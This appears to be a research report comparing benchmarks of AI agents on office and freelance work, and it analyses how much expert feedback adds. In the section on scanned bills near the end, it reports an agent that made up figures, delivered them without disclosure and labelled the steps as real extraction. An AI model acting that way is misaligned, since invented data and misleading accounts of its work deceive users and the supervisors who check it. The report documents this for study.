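| Data science | 14 | 64% → 93% | 57% → 57% | 50% → 57% |
| Engineering and architecture | 91 | 56% → 60% | 33% → 56% | 30% → 51% |
| Writing | 43 | 51% → 61% | 4% → 16% | 14% → 31% |
| Accounting and consulting | 51 | 31% → 42% | 15% → 24% | 21% → 31% |
| Sales and marketing | 59 | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Translation | 12 | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |
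| Admin support | 33 | 21% → 27% | 6% → 15% | 6% → 18% |

The job counts for web and admin work are inferred from the percentages, and the other counts come from the paper. The category results don't quite match the overall results. Weighted by number of jobs, they give Claude about 43% before feedback, compared with the overall figure of 39.8%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Engineering is the largest category, and its results are more informative than those for data science. Feedback rescued about 21 engineering jobs for Gemini and 19 for GPT-5, but only about four for Claude. After feedback, all three agents were within 9 points of one another. Plausibly, the comments mostly gave the weaker agents information that Claude had worked out on its first attempt. If so, a better model can replace much of this kind of feedback.

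### Would a second attempt have been enough?

Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't have agents retry the failed jobs without feedback, so they can't separate the value of the feedback from a "second-chance" effect. Other studies suggest that this effect could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

A second attempt at each Workspace-Bench task recovered only about 2% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's failures. Retries helped much more in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), which tested agents that write control code for tasks such as lifting and stacking. Fresh attempts recovered 70.6% of failures, while asking the agent to reflect on its failure first recovered 56.0% and took longer. Neither setting is much like a $50 freelance job, but the second result is a reason not to assume that reflecting on a failure always works better than starting again.

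*Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to providing the missing control group, and it used newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The critics were language models, not people. Five models attempted 30 tasks each from a test of specialist knowledge, with up to five attempts per task. Of the criteria that a model failed on its first attempt, Yen and colleagues counted how many it met in its best later attempt.

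| What the model received before trying again | Failed criteria repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answer | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a model that hadn't seen the criteria | 36.8% |
| A critique from a model that had seen the criteria | 73.8% |

More than a third of the failed criteria were met on a fresh attempt with no help. Critiques from a model that hadn't seen the criteria led to no more fixes than fresh attempts did, while critiques from a model that had seen them led to twice as many. A human expert might be better than a model at critiquing work without a list of criteria, because the expert may know things the model doesn't, but this experiment can't show whether that's true.

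The result also depends on the kind of work. In coding tests, just telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 that its program had failed raised its success rate by 17 to 26 percentage points compared with fresh attempts. Yen and colleagues suggest that the model can work out for itself why a program failed. It has much less information for working out why a marketing plan failed.

Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) found in *Trace2Eval* that feedback helped more than a second attempt alone. They reconstructed 129 coding tasks from real users' sessions and had language models write repair instructions based on a rubric. Revising with those instructions raised quality scores by an average of 10 points across 19 combinations of model and harness. Repeating the original request, with the first version still in place, produced smaller gains. As in the previous study, the feedback and the grades were based on the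 same rubric.

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), which used comments from real users, a language model acting as judge preferred revisions made without the user's comment to revisions made with it, by 57.3% to 28.9%. The title implies that the fault lies with the judge. UpBench avoids this problem by using human graders, but the freelancers who graded the work also wrote the feedback, and they may have been quicker to pass a version that included changes they had asked for. Yi and colleagues didn't measure how often two graders would agree.

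### Criteria that an agent couldn't guess

Feedback seems to work much better when the critic has seen the criteria, so it matters whether the agents in UpBench had seen the rubric. In the paper's pseudocode, the agent receives the rubric on both attempts. The text is less clear, and lists only the job description, attachments and earlier submissions as the agents' inputs.

If the agents had the rubric from the start, the comments couldn't have revealed it. In that case, the agents failed most jobs despite having the full list of requirements, and a client who had written only a job post would probably have got worse results. If the agents didn't have the rubric, a comment on each criterion told them exactly what the grader would check next time.

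In one of Upwork's sample jobs, a company that serves doctors wants a 500-word blog post, and its job post says that the topic and keywords will follow later. Yet the rubric requires the title "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat" and three mentions of a Dr. Lalezari. One critical criterion is that the post contains 621 words, "which meets the required 500 words". These criteria seem to describe a finished article, although Yi and colleagues write that the freelancers had no access to earlier deliverables. Unless the attached PDF contained these details, an agent could write a good post on another topic and fail, and a comment giving the expected title would correct the topic.

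In a real office, a manager who says "this should have been about obesity" gives the agent useful information it couldn't have known. But saying so takes no medical or editorial skill, and the manager could have included it in the original request. Rabinovich concludes from the results that "human intuition and domain expertise remain essential". To support that conclusion, UpBench would need to separate comments that improved the work from comments that revealed a requirement.

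### Why most failed jobs stayed failed

Even with expert comments, Claude failed again on 122 of the 159 jobs it retried, and GPT-5 failed again on 192 of 237. Rubric pass rates, which also count partial progress, rose by an average of 6 to 9 points across all jobs.

Missing tools explain some of the remaining failures. People Managing People points out that the job of finding marketing contacts failed both with and without the expert. The agent had no web access, so it was unlikely to succeed.

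Agents also don't always follow the feedback. Yen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 classify 842 revisions, and it judged that 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% some of it and 22% none. In one task, the model was supposed to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline other topics, but it answered a question about whether AI makes painting irrelevant. GPT-5.2 was told that it should have declined, but it kept the answer through all five attempts and changed only which side job it recommended. Given the same kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Flash added the refusal on its third attempt and passed on its fourth.

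Repairs can also damage parts that were fine before. In Shi and colleagues' study, Claude Fable 5, running in the Claude Code harness, raised its average score from 92.4% to 97.4% after feedback. It improved on 71 of the 129 tasks but got worse on 34. An expert who comments on a draft should therefore check the whole next version, which takes more work than reading a list of changes. In *EvoLink-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on long series of connected tasks, most runs that retried after feedback also ended without a pass.

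More rounds might help a little. Yi and colleagues fitted a curve to Claude's results over three attempts and estimated that its completion rate would level off at 57%. But they warn that predictions from the curve are unreliable, and a curve with three free parameters will fit almost any three points.

### Upwork's interest in the result

Upwork earns money when people hire freelancers, so it benefits from a finding that agents need freelancers. Rabinovich wrote that the result "validates our core thesis", and Upwork announced it to investors. A month earlier, the company's chief financial officer had called AI "a huge overhang for our valuation" in an interview that VentureBeat quotes. Upwork is also developing Uma, an agent that divides clients' projects between people and AI systems.

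This doesn't make the data wrong. The paper reports both the absolute gains and the lack of a control group, and the index page shows a sample job that the expert couldn't rescue. Upwork also chose easy jobs, which gave the agents a better chance of succeeding alone. The slant is mostly in the publicity, which headlined one weak agent's relative gain. VentureBeat also reported that the research had passed peer review for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* (Terzolo, Yi and colleagues), the team's paper on the conference website, has initial results for writing jobs only, so the reviewers may never have seen the figures for all 322 jobs.

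Yi and colleagues call their results "conservative estimates of achievable performance" because the agents were basic and the standard for completion was strict. That description fits the agents' completion rates, but not necessarily the expert's contribution. An agent with a browser would have completed some of these jobs without help, and part of the measured gain may come from giving the agent a second attempt.

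### No rerun with newer models

All three models are now more than a year old. Upwork promised to keep the benchmark up to date, but in August 2026 the index page still had only the 2025 results. Its later research is about the labour market. Upwork (2026) surveyed 2,400 skilled workers in July about freelancing, and OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a joint project with Upwork from November, looks at how demand for freelancers is changing. Neither repeats the feedback experiment.

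Newer agents would almost certainly complete more of these jobs alone, leaving experts fewer failed attempts to correct. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent's success rate on the Remote Labor Index, a separate test with freelance projects, has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%. In Shi and colleagues' study, the model that did best on the first attempt, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, gained only 5 points from feedback, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 19 in the same harness.

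But newer models may also make better use of comments. In one of Yen and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 failed all 30 specialist tasks on the first attempt, then completed half of them within five attempts when given critiques based on the grading criteria. If current agents respond as well to Upwork's freelancers, the rescue rate could be well above 23%, even if far fewer jobs are left to rescue.

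## Benchmarks of agents working alone, and how fast scores have risen

Researchers have mostly tested agents newer than Upwork's working alone. These tests can't measure how much an expert adds, but they do put an upper bound on it. If an agent completes 45% of tasks alone, an expert can raise that rate by at most 55 points. Most of the scores have at least roughly doubled within a year. The best agents still fail to finish more than half of the long tasks.

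TheAgentCompany (2024), an early test of this kind, placed agents in a simulated software company, where the best agent completed about a quarter of the tasks. In June 2026, the best agent on a new benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, also completed about a quarter. Agents improved in between, but researchers tend to write a harder test once agents do well on the old one, so scores start again near the bottom. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scored 83.5% on an older test of short computer tasks but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Measuring progress therefore requires giving several generations of models the same test.

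### As good as a professional's, or good enough for a client?

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's work with a professional's. Its tasks are based on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Expert graders compare the two deliverables without knowing which is the model's, then choose the better one or call it a tie. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of its comparisons and GPT-5.2 Thinking 70.9%, according to OpenAI figures reported by the news site Aigazine.

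*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 whole freelance projects, most bought from freelancers who had already done the work. Each comes with the brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours (median 11.5) and cost $633, far more than the small jobs in Upwork's experiment. Human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

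GPT-5.2 scored 32 points higher than GPT-5 on GDPval, but at most 0.83 points higher on the freelance projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The RLI leaderboard lists GPT-5 at 1.67% and GPT-5.2 at no more than 2.5%, which is equivalent to 4 and at most 6 of the 240 projects. The two tests may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

The kind of work probably explains most of the gap. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The projects in their own benchmark include product design, architecture, animation and game development. An agent that writes a good market summary may be unable to animate an advertisement, and that failure lowers its automation rate. GDPval is closer to the office work compared in this report, so a low automation rate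 is a poor forecast of how an agent would do on a finance manager's quarterly report.

The tests also use different standards. A report can beat a professional's because it is clearer and better laid out, yet contain a wrong total that would make the client send it back. So a 71% rate of wins and ties doesn't mean that 71% of the files are ready to use. The freelance test may instead undercount acceptable work, because its three-point scale has no grade for work that meets the brief less well than the professional's but that a client would still accept.

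Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics but found that a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Their evaluators therefore judge each deliverable as a whole.

The comparison with professionals has become harder to follow. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that OpenAI left GDPval out of its launch materials for that model in September 2026. A variant called GDPval-AA, part of an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives models points instead. Vellum, a software company, quotes 1,853 points for Claude Fable 5.1, 1,723 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,711 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These points rank the models but don't measure how often a model's work is as good as a professional's.

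### From 6 freelance projects to 38

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. In a July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 projects) for Claude Fable 5. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gave 16.1% for Fable 5 at the time. The leaderboard has no results yet for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

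Better models explain only part of the rise. The first agents could spend up to $30 per project, while the July agents could spend up to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The July agents also had up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. They worked with a critic, a second agent that opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center found the critic especially useful because agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work, but it doesn't report how much the critic added. The leaderboard lists no older model in the new setup, so the effects of model, harness and budget can't be separated.

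The critic reviews the agent's work before the agent tries again, as a human expert would. Upwork's agents had no such critic, and for a few dollars software may now provide part of what the company's freelancers contributed in 2025.

Some evidence also weighs against leaving the checking entirely to AI. One project called for a floor plan, a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, along with a malformed 3D model that didn't match it. An evaluator has to open the model to notice these problems. The Center built an AI judge for such checks and tuned it on older agents until its overall acceptance rate matched the human evaluators', but it accepted far too much of the newer agents' work.

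| Agent | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Older agents, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models well, so it can track progress, but anyone who relied on it to approve deliverables would have accepted many bad ones. Managers would miss some of these flaws too, because they usually lack the professional's version, which the human evaluators had for comparison.

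Scale Labs' analysis of failed projects at the leaderboard's launch gives some idea of what an expert would have had to fix. Poor quality was a problem in 45.6% of them, missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%, and corrupt or wrong files in 17.6%. Some projects had more than one of these problems. An expert can ask for a missing file in a minute, but might have to rebuild an amateurish 3D model.

### Partly finished and completely finished

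OSWorld 2.0, from the research group XLANG Lab, tests agents on 108 long computer tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim by following a tutorial, finding the correct amount among untidy receipts, and tracing the order through an email account and a bank account. While it works, a new email changes what it should do, and the records contain a contradiction that only the user can resolve. The agent isn't entirely alone, because a simulated user with limited knowledge answers questions, but it has to decide to ask them.

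Each *OSWorld 2.0* task has about 27 checkpoints. The benchmark reports the share of tasks in which an agent passed every checkpoint and a partial score for the checkpoints it passed. At the benchmark's launch in June, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. In December, Claude Opus 5 led the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page, with 44.3% of the tasks completed and a partial score of 77.7%.

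The two figures together show how far the agents got with the tasks they didn't finish. Completed tasks earn full credit, so the rest of the partial score comes from the unfinished ones:

Opus 4.8: (54.8 − 20.6) / (100 − 20.6) ≈ 43%

Opus 5: (77.7 − 44.3) / (100 − 44.3) ≈ 60%

So agents leave fewer tasks unfinished, and those tasks are closer to done on average. An expert who repairs an agent's work therefore has less to fix, though problems in nearly correct work can take longer to diagnose than those in work that is obviously wrong.

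The causes of failure also suggest how a person could help. The agents in the original study could operate the software well enough, but they forgot constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final check. They spent under 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their own errors. Someone watching could correct many of these mistakes with one sentence. Newer models may already make fewer of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement says the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome.

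How much scores have risen is uncertain, because Snorkel AI's leaderboard lists Opus 5 at its highest effort setting twice, with 44.3% and 31.4% of tasks completed. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, warns that the June and August versions of the benchmark differ in tasks and grading, and that companies don't all run the same version. Anthropic reported 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 after modifying tasks and grading. Google's 69.2% for Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra are partial scores on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. Even the lower score for Opus 5 is one and a half times the best result in June.

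Agents have also become faster. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7 points lower.

The Berkeley benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, covers more specialised work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes it as more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields, which agents carry out in real software. Graders compare the results with a reference that the agent can't see. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*, Yiyou Sun, one of the benchmark's creators, told a reporter that the group wanted to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists 122 public tasks, including 19 in business and finance. One of these is to turn a company's annual report into a structured table, and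 a legal task is to calculate fees from a billing register.

In June, GPT-5.5 came first with 24%, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 22%, according to a newspaper report reprinted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *No Grade Inflation at Berkeley for AI* (2026). The College Fix reported that the models averaged 2.6% on the hardest tasks. As of December, GPT-6.2 Astra leads version 1.1 with 47.5%, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 (46.9%), Qwen 4 (46.7%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (45.9%). On 122 tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Gemini 4 Carbon is only about two tasks.

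June's results may come from a different set of tasks, so comparing scores within version 1.1 is safer. On that version, GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass rate of 30.3% and GPT-6 Astra had 42.6%. The rise to 47.5% in November therefore looks like part of a steady trend.

OpenAI's table lists scores on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 score is more than twice its pass rate in June. OpenAI doesn't specify which measure the table uses, but partial credit could explain the difference. On the version 1.1 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra has an average score of 73.1% and a pass rate of 42.6%. Fable 5 did not change over the summer, so comparing its two figures directly would wrongly suggest that its performance had doubled.

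### People at 28 out of 100

*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to ordinary office work, with tasks involving documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Office workers proposed 1,715 tasks from their own jobs, and the benchmark uses 100 long ones of the kind an assistant or intern might receive. The agent gets a request and the input files, some of which contain images or videos with details it needs.

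Code grades each task in two stages. The file must first pass every usability check, such as whether it opens and can be edited, or the task scores zero. If it passes, the agent earns points for each requirement it meets and loses points for damage, such as unwanted changes that the user would have to undo. Suppose the requirements are worth 20 points, and an agent earns 14 but loses 4 for spoiling the layout. Its score is (14 − 4) / 20 = 50%.

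The human scores come from 20 junior workers, who did the tasks without AI. At least two attempted each task.

| | Score | Time per task | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior workers | 27.8 | 2.3 hours | $6.86 |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.9 | 31 minutes | $1.48 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.5 | 12 minutes | $0.22 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 17.0 | 23 minutes | $0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.5 | 11 minutes | $0.61 |
| MiniMax M3 | 13.8 | 2.3 hours | $1.76 |

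The best agent reached about 64% of the human score. The human score of 27.8 is itself low, in large part because the grading was strict. Even the best human submission scored zero on 29% of the tasks, compared with 38% for Qwen3.7-Plus, which had the fewest zeros among the agents. People presumably did a lot of usable work that the grading code gave no credit for, and the agents must have too.

The 10-point gap also depends on how Zhou and colleagues chose the human result. For each task, they took the best submission from at least two people but used an ordinary run for each agent. Taking the best of two attempts would have helped the agents too. The gap also changes when tasks are weighted by their estimated market price, with Qwen3.7-Plus reaching 74% of the human result.

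The bigger problem is that Zhou and colleagues, who work at Baidu, tested no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Three of the five models they tested also appear in the OSWorld 2.0 results, where Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax M3 each completed 4.6% of the tasks and Qwen3.7-Plus 2.8%, against 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. If the ranking is similar for office files, the strongest agents of July 2026 may already have matched the junior workers. The published gap is therefore a poor guide to late 2026, and it compares agents with junior workers, not with experts.

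In a further experiment on this kind of work, the harness made a large difference. Kimi K2.6 scored 14.4 when it could only edit the files by writing code, and 0.8 when it could only click and type on the screen as a person would. On the much shorter office tasks in the older OSWorld test, clicking and typing scored higher than writing code, 68.9 to 55.6.

### Long tasks and missing information

On OSWorld 2.0, completion falls almost to zero on the longest tasks, and scores on OmegaUse-OfficeVal are also lower on tasks that take people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, however, agents do about as well on projects that took a freelancer many hours as on short ones, or slightly better.

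These results are compatible. The freelance projects vary so much that length does little to predict how hard one is for an agent. The Center for AI Safety gives two examples. A skilled professional can transcribe music quickly, but agents can't do it reliably, while digital art takes people hours and current models minutes. Office tasks are more alike, so a longer one mostly means more steps and more chances to make an error that spoils the rest. A company could use length as a rough guide when splitting office work between people and agents, but length would be a poor guide for design work.

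The tests also differ in what the agent has to find out for itself. The freelancers who supplied the Remote Labor Index's projects also supplied all the necessary briefs and files, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client. In OSWorld 2.0 and Workspace-Bench, the agent has to work out which information matters. A person helping with the freelance projects would mostly need professional skill, while one helping with the computer tasks might only need to know which receipt is the right one. A score on one kind of test doesn't predict the value of the help needed on the other.

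### How far the scores have moved

The table lists an early and a later result for each test. Figures are comparable only within a row, and even then, the tasks or grading may have changed between the two results for Agents' Last Exam and OSWorld 2.0.

| Test | What the score measures | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Projects a client would accept | 2.5%, Manus, October 2025 | 15.8%, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
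| GDPval | Comparisons won or tied against a professional | 38.8%, GPT-5 | 70.9%, GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Tasks completed in full | 20.6%, Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 44.3%, Claude Opus 5 |
| Agents' Last Exam | Tasks completed in full | 24%, GPT-5.5, June 2026 | 47.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Average score, with people at 27.8 | 17.9, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | none |

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the three models in Upwork's feedback experiment, are near the bottom of the Remote Labor Index, with scores of 1.67% and 0.83%. Fable 5 scored more than nine times as high as GPT-5, though with a better harness and a larger budget.

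Some office tasks remain very hard for agents, however. Snorkel AI's December listings include MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. The best result is 15.8%, for OpenAI's Astra in the Codex harness, and the same model scores only half that in ChatGPT. The top score is 21.2% on WorkplaceAgents, a test of workplace deliverables, and 25.1% on a test of financial workflows. An agent that completes nearly half of one set of professional tasks can fail four fifths of another, so a company can't assume the higher figure applies to its own work.

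### What is left for the expert

The gain from an expert who comments on failed work depends on how many jobs fail and how many of those the comments rescue. If *a* is the share that the agent completes alone and *r* is the rescue rate,

gain = r × (1 − a).

In Upwork's experiment, GPT-5 completed about 20% of jobs alone and had a rescue rate of 19%, so retrying every failed job with comments would add 0.19 × 0.80, or 15 percentage points. If a newer agent completed 60% of the same jobs alone, comments would add only 8 points at the same rescue rate. To add 15 points again, the rescue rate would have to be 38%.

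The rescue rate could rise or fall as agents improve. The OSWorld 2.0 results suggest that newer agents' failed attempts are closer to complete, which should make them easier to rescue. But the jobs a strong agent still fails are probably the harder ones, and on some of them the expert may have to do the work instead of commenting on it. None of these benchmarks measures *r*, so we can't tell from a rising *a* how much the expert contributes.

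The formula also covers only one arrangement. When an expert uses the agent as a tool, a better agent can raise the expert-with-agent score as well as the agent's own, so the gap between the two scores can stay the same or even widen.

Failures are harder to find when agents are better. An expert reviewing an agent that fails four jobs in five will find something to fix in most deliverables, but if the agent fails one in five, the expert has to read five deliverables on average to find a bad one, unless something else can flag it.

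## Screen recordings of people and agents doing the same work

Recordings of people and agents doing the same job can show at which step an agent fails and whether a person would have got past it. A benchmark score shows only how often the agent fails. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings of 48 professionals and four agent systems on the same 16 tasks. The agents worked about eight times as fast and cost a fraction as much, but they got far more of the work wrong.

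The Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study is best known for three figures about people who use AI. The 24.3% speed-up comes from about nine recordings, the 17.7% slowdown from about three, and the 68.7% teamwork gain from what seems to be a single task.

### Choosing the tasks and the workers

Wang and colleagues used O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, to identify 287 occupations that involve computer work. They grouped the work into skills and kept five: data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They estimate that these cover 71.9% of the daily tasks in those occupations. They left out communication and decision-making because they wanted to study agents that work alone.

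The 16 tasks include comparing a budget with actual spending, matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a job description and designing a company's landing page. Most come from TheAgentCompany, the simulated software company from 2024. Three freelancers hired through Upwork did each task with whatever software they liked, including AI tools, which gave 48 human recordings. The four agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source harness OpenHands running GPT-4o and, separately, Claude Sonnet 4. Each agent did each task once, which gave 64 agent recordings.

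### From clicks to comparable steps

The recorder logged every click, scroll and keypress, and took a screenshot each time. Human recordings averaged 5,831 actions, and merging consecutive keypresses and scrolls reduced that to 981. Agent recordings averaged 34, partly because an agent can write an entire file in one action. Comparing the recordings action by action would not have been useful, so Wang and colleagues turned both kinds into sequences of steps.

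The software first measures how much the picture changes between consecutive screenshots. A big change, such as a switch from a browser to a code editor, marks a possible boundary between steps. But zooming in on a page also changes the picture a lot, so a language model then merges neighbouring segments that use the same program for the same purpose. For example, adjusting column widths, making the header bold and adding borders become one step, "apply formatting to data sheet". The model then groups small steps under larger goals until it reaches the whole task.

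To compare two workers, a language model pairs up steps in which they do the same thing, and the researchers correct the pairs by hand. The alignment score is the share of both workers' steps that are paired. If a person and an agent each take five steps and four steps from each are paired, the score is 8/10, or 80%.

The main text gives the alignment between people and agents as 83%. The appendix gives 74.6% for all pairs of a person and an agent, and 84.4% for pairs in which the agent reached the end of the task and the person used no AI. Pairs of people scored 83.5%. So agents that reached the end followed much the same outline as a person would. This similarity is not very impressive, since almost any way of producing a quarterly report involves finding the files, calculating the totals and writing the text.

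The similarity mostly disappears one level further down, in the smaller steps. The agents' steps had an alignment of 34.9% with those of people who wrote programs and 7.1% with those of people who didn't.

Because the model labels each recording separately, it may describe the same action in different words. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* and use a mostly fixed list of labels instead. They got a similar result with a different set of recordings, which covered 30 computer tasks. An agent's patterns of clicks and keypresses scored 43 out of 100 for similarity to those of sighted users, who scored 86 with one another. For methods, such as opening or editing something, the scores were 74 and 77. The agent usually reached the same main goal as the people, but it often skipped extras like looking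 for help or closing spare windows, and it made fewer corrections.

### Speed, cost and success

Wang and colleagues graded the work with programs that check several points in each task and give partial credit, so their "success rate" is closer to the share of checks passed than to the share of tasks completed.

| Skill | Tasks | People | Average agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 4 | 82.3% | 52.1% | 71.9%, Manus |
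| Engineering | 4 | 91.7% | 25.0% | 41.7%, OpenHands with Claude |
| Computation | 4 | 71.5% | 49.3% | 67.4%, Manus |
| Writing | 2 | 94.4% | 64.6% | 91.7%, OpenHands with Claude |
| Design | 2 | 91.7% | 60.6% | 65.0%, ChatGPT Agent |
| All | 16 | 84.6% | 47.3% | 53.0%, Manus |

The weakest agent, OpenHands with GPT-4o, scored 34.5% overall. The four agents scored 32 to 50 percentage points below people, or 37% to 59% lower in relative terms.

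The figure that usually gets quoted is slightly different. Wang and colleagues write that the agents' success rates were "32.5–49.5% lower" than people's. That is close to the gap in percentage points, but it doesn't match exactly at either end. In the appendix, they use the same range for another comparison, between each agent's success rate and how far it got through the task. OpenHands with GPT-4o got 68.5% of the way and scored 34.5%, and

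(68.5 − 34.5) / 68.5 ≈ 49.6%,

which is almost exactly the top of the range. So the published range probably describes how much of the agents' apparent progress was wrong, and its resemblance to the gap with people looks like a coincidence. Anyone who wants the gap with people should use the 32 to 50 points.

Even that overstates the gap between people and the best agent, Manus, on office work. Manus scored zero on all four engineering tasks, which included setting up software and running servers. Without those tasks, Manus's average rises to 70.7% and the human average falls to 82.3%, so the gap shrinks from 32 points to 12. OpenHands with GPT-4o would still be 44 points behind. These averages come from 12 tasks, each run once per agent, so a single run can shift an agent's score by several points.

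The speed advantage is much larger. On tasks that both completed, agents took 88.3% less time than people. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that agents work "88.3–96.6% faster", but the 96.6% is a reduction in the number of actions, and an agent can write a whole file in one action. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. There are no cost figures for Manus or ChatGPT Agent.

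Neither the time nor the cost includes reviewing the agent's work. The work failed about half of the checks, so someone would have to find the errors before a company could use the files, and that person's time could easily cost more than the agent did.

### Programs for visual work, and invented bills

Agents wrote programs in 93.8% of cases, even when they could have clicked and typed in ordinary software. For the landing page, OpenHands with GPT-4o drew the page with a basic image library, OpenHands with Claude wrote HTML, and ChatGPT Agent used an image generator. All the agents made pages that suited only a laptop, while two of the three people also made theirs work on phones and tablets, though the instructions hadn't asked for that.

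A script cleans 10,000 rows of a spreadsheet faster than a person and with fewer mistakes, but writing programs becomes a weakness when the work depends on seeing something.

One task was to copy the figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, which the people found trivial. One agent couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered them in an Excel file, without mentioning the fabrication in its reasoning. In another case, an agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it went online to look for them. Searching online may have done no harm because the reports were public, but if they had been a company's private accounts, the agent would have ended up with another company's data or no data at all.

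Ordinary mistakes were more common than fabrication, at least in data analysis. Calculations there were wrong in 6 of 16 runs (37.5%), often because of a false assumption about the instructions.

Invented data is particularly hard to catch when an agent takes over the work and an expert supervises. Wang and colleagues divided one run with invented data into labeled steps. One label described extracting data from "5 receipts just viewed", but the agent was making up five entries, so an expert following the run through those labels would have seen nothing wrong.

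*From Review to Reuse* (2026) tested whether a better display helps by having 20 people review finished agent runs that contained errors, with or without a diagram of the steps. They understood the runs better and found more errors with the diagram, but they mainly succeeded at finding errors when they cross-checked several sources of evidence, which in the case of the bills means opening them.

Showing the agent how to do the job worked better. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent the steps from a human recording, it looked at the bills one at a time, collected the figures and got the task right. An expert could record such a demonstration once and use it for every later batch, which would take much less work than correcting each spreadsheet. Human steps didn't help an agent that was stuck looking for files, probably because it already had the right plan and couldn't carry it out.

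### Handing over one step or the whole task

The freelancers could use AI, and about 12 of the 48 human recordings involved an AI tool. In about nine of these, the person used it for a particular step, such as asking ChatGPT for logo ideas. In the other three or so, the person gave the tool the whole task and then worked on its output.

People who used AI for single steps were 24.3% faster than people who used none, and their way of working hardly changed. Their workflows aligned 76.8% with those of people who worked without AI, whose workflows aligned 84.0% with one another. People who handed the whole task to AI were 17.7% slower, and their workflows aligned only 40.3% with those of people who worked without it. They did little of the work themselves and spent their time talking to the AI, reading its output and fixing its programs.

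The sample is too small to support a rule that professionals should delegate steps but never whole tasks. For example, if people without AI took 100 minutes and three people who handed over the task took 95, 100 and 158 minutes, the three would be almost 18% slower on average, even though only one of them was slow. Wang and colleagues write that they tested their quantitative findings for statistical significance, but no test can establish much from a group of three.

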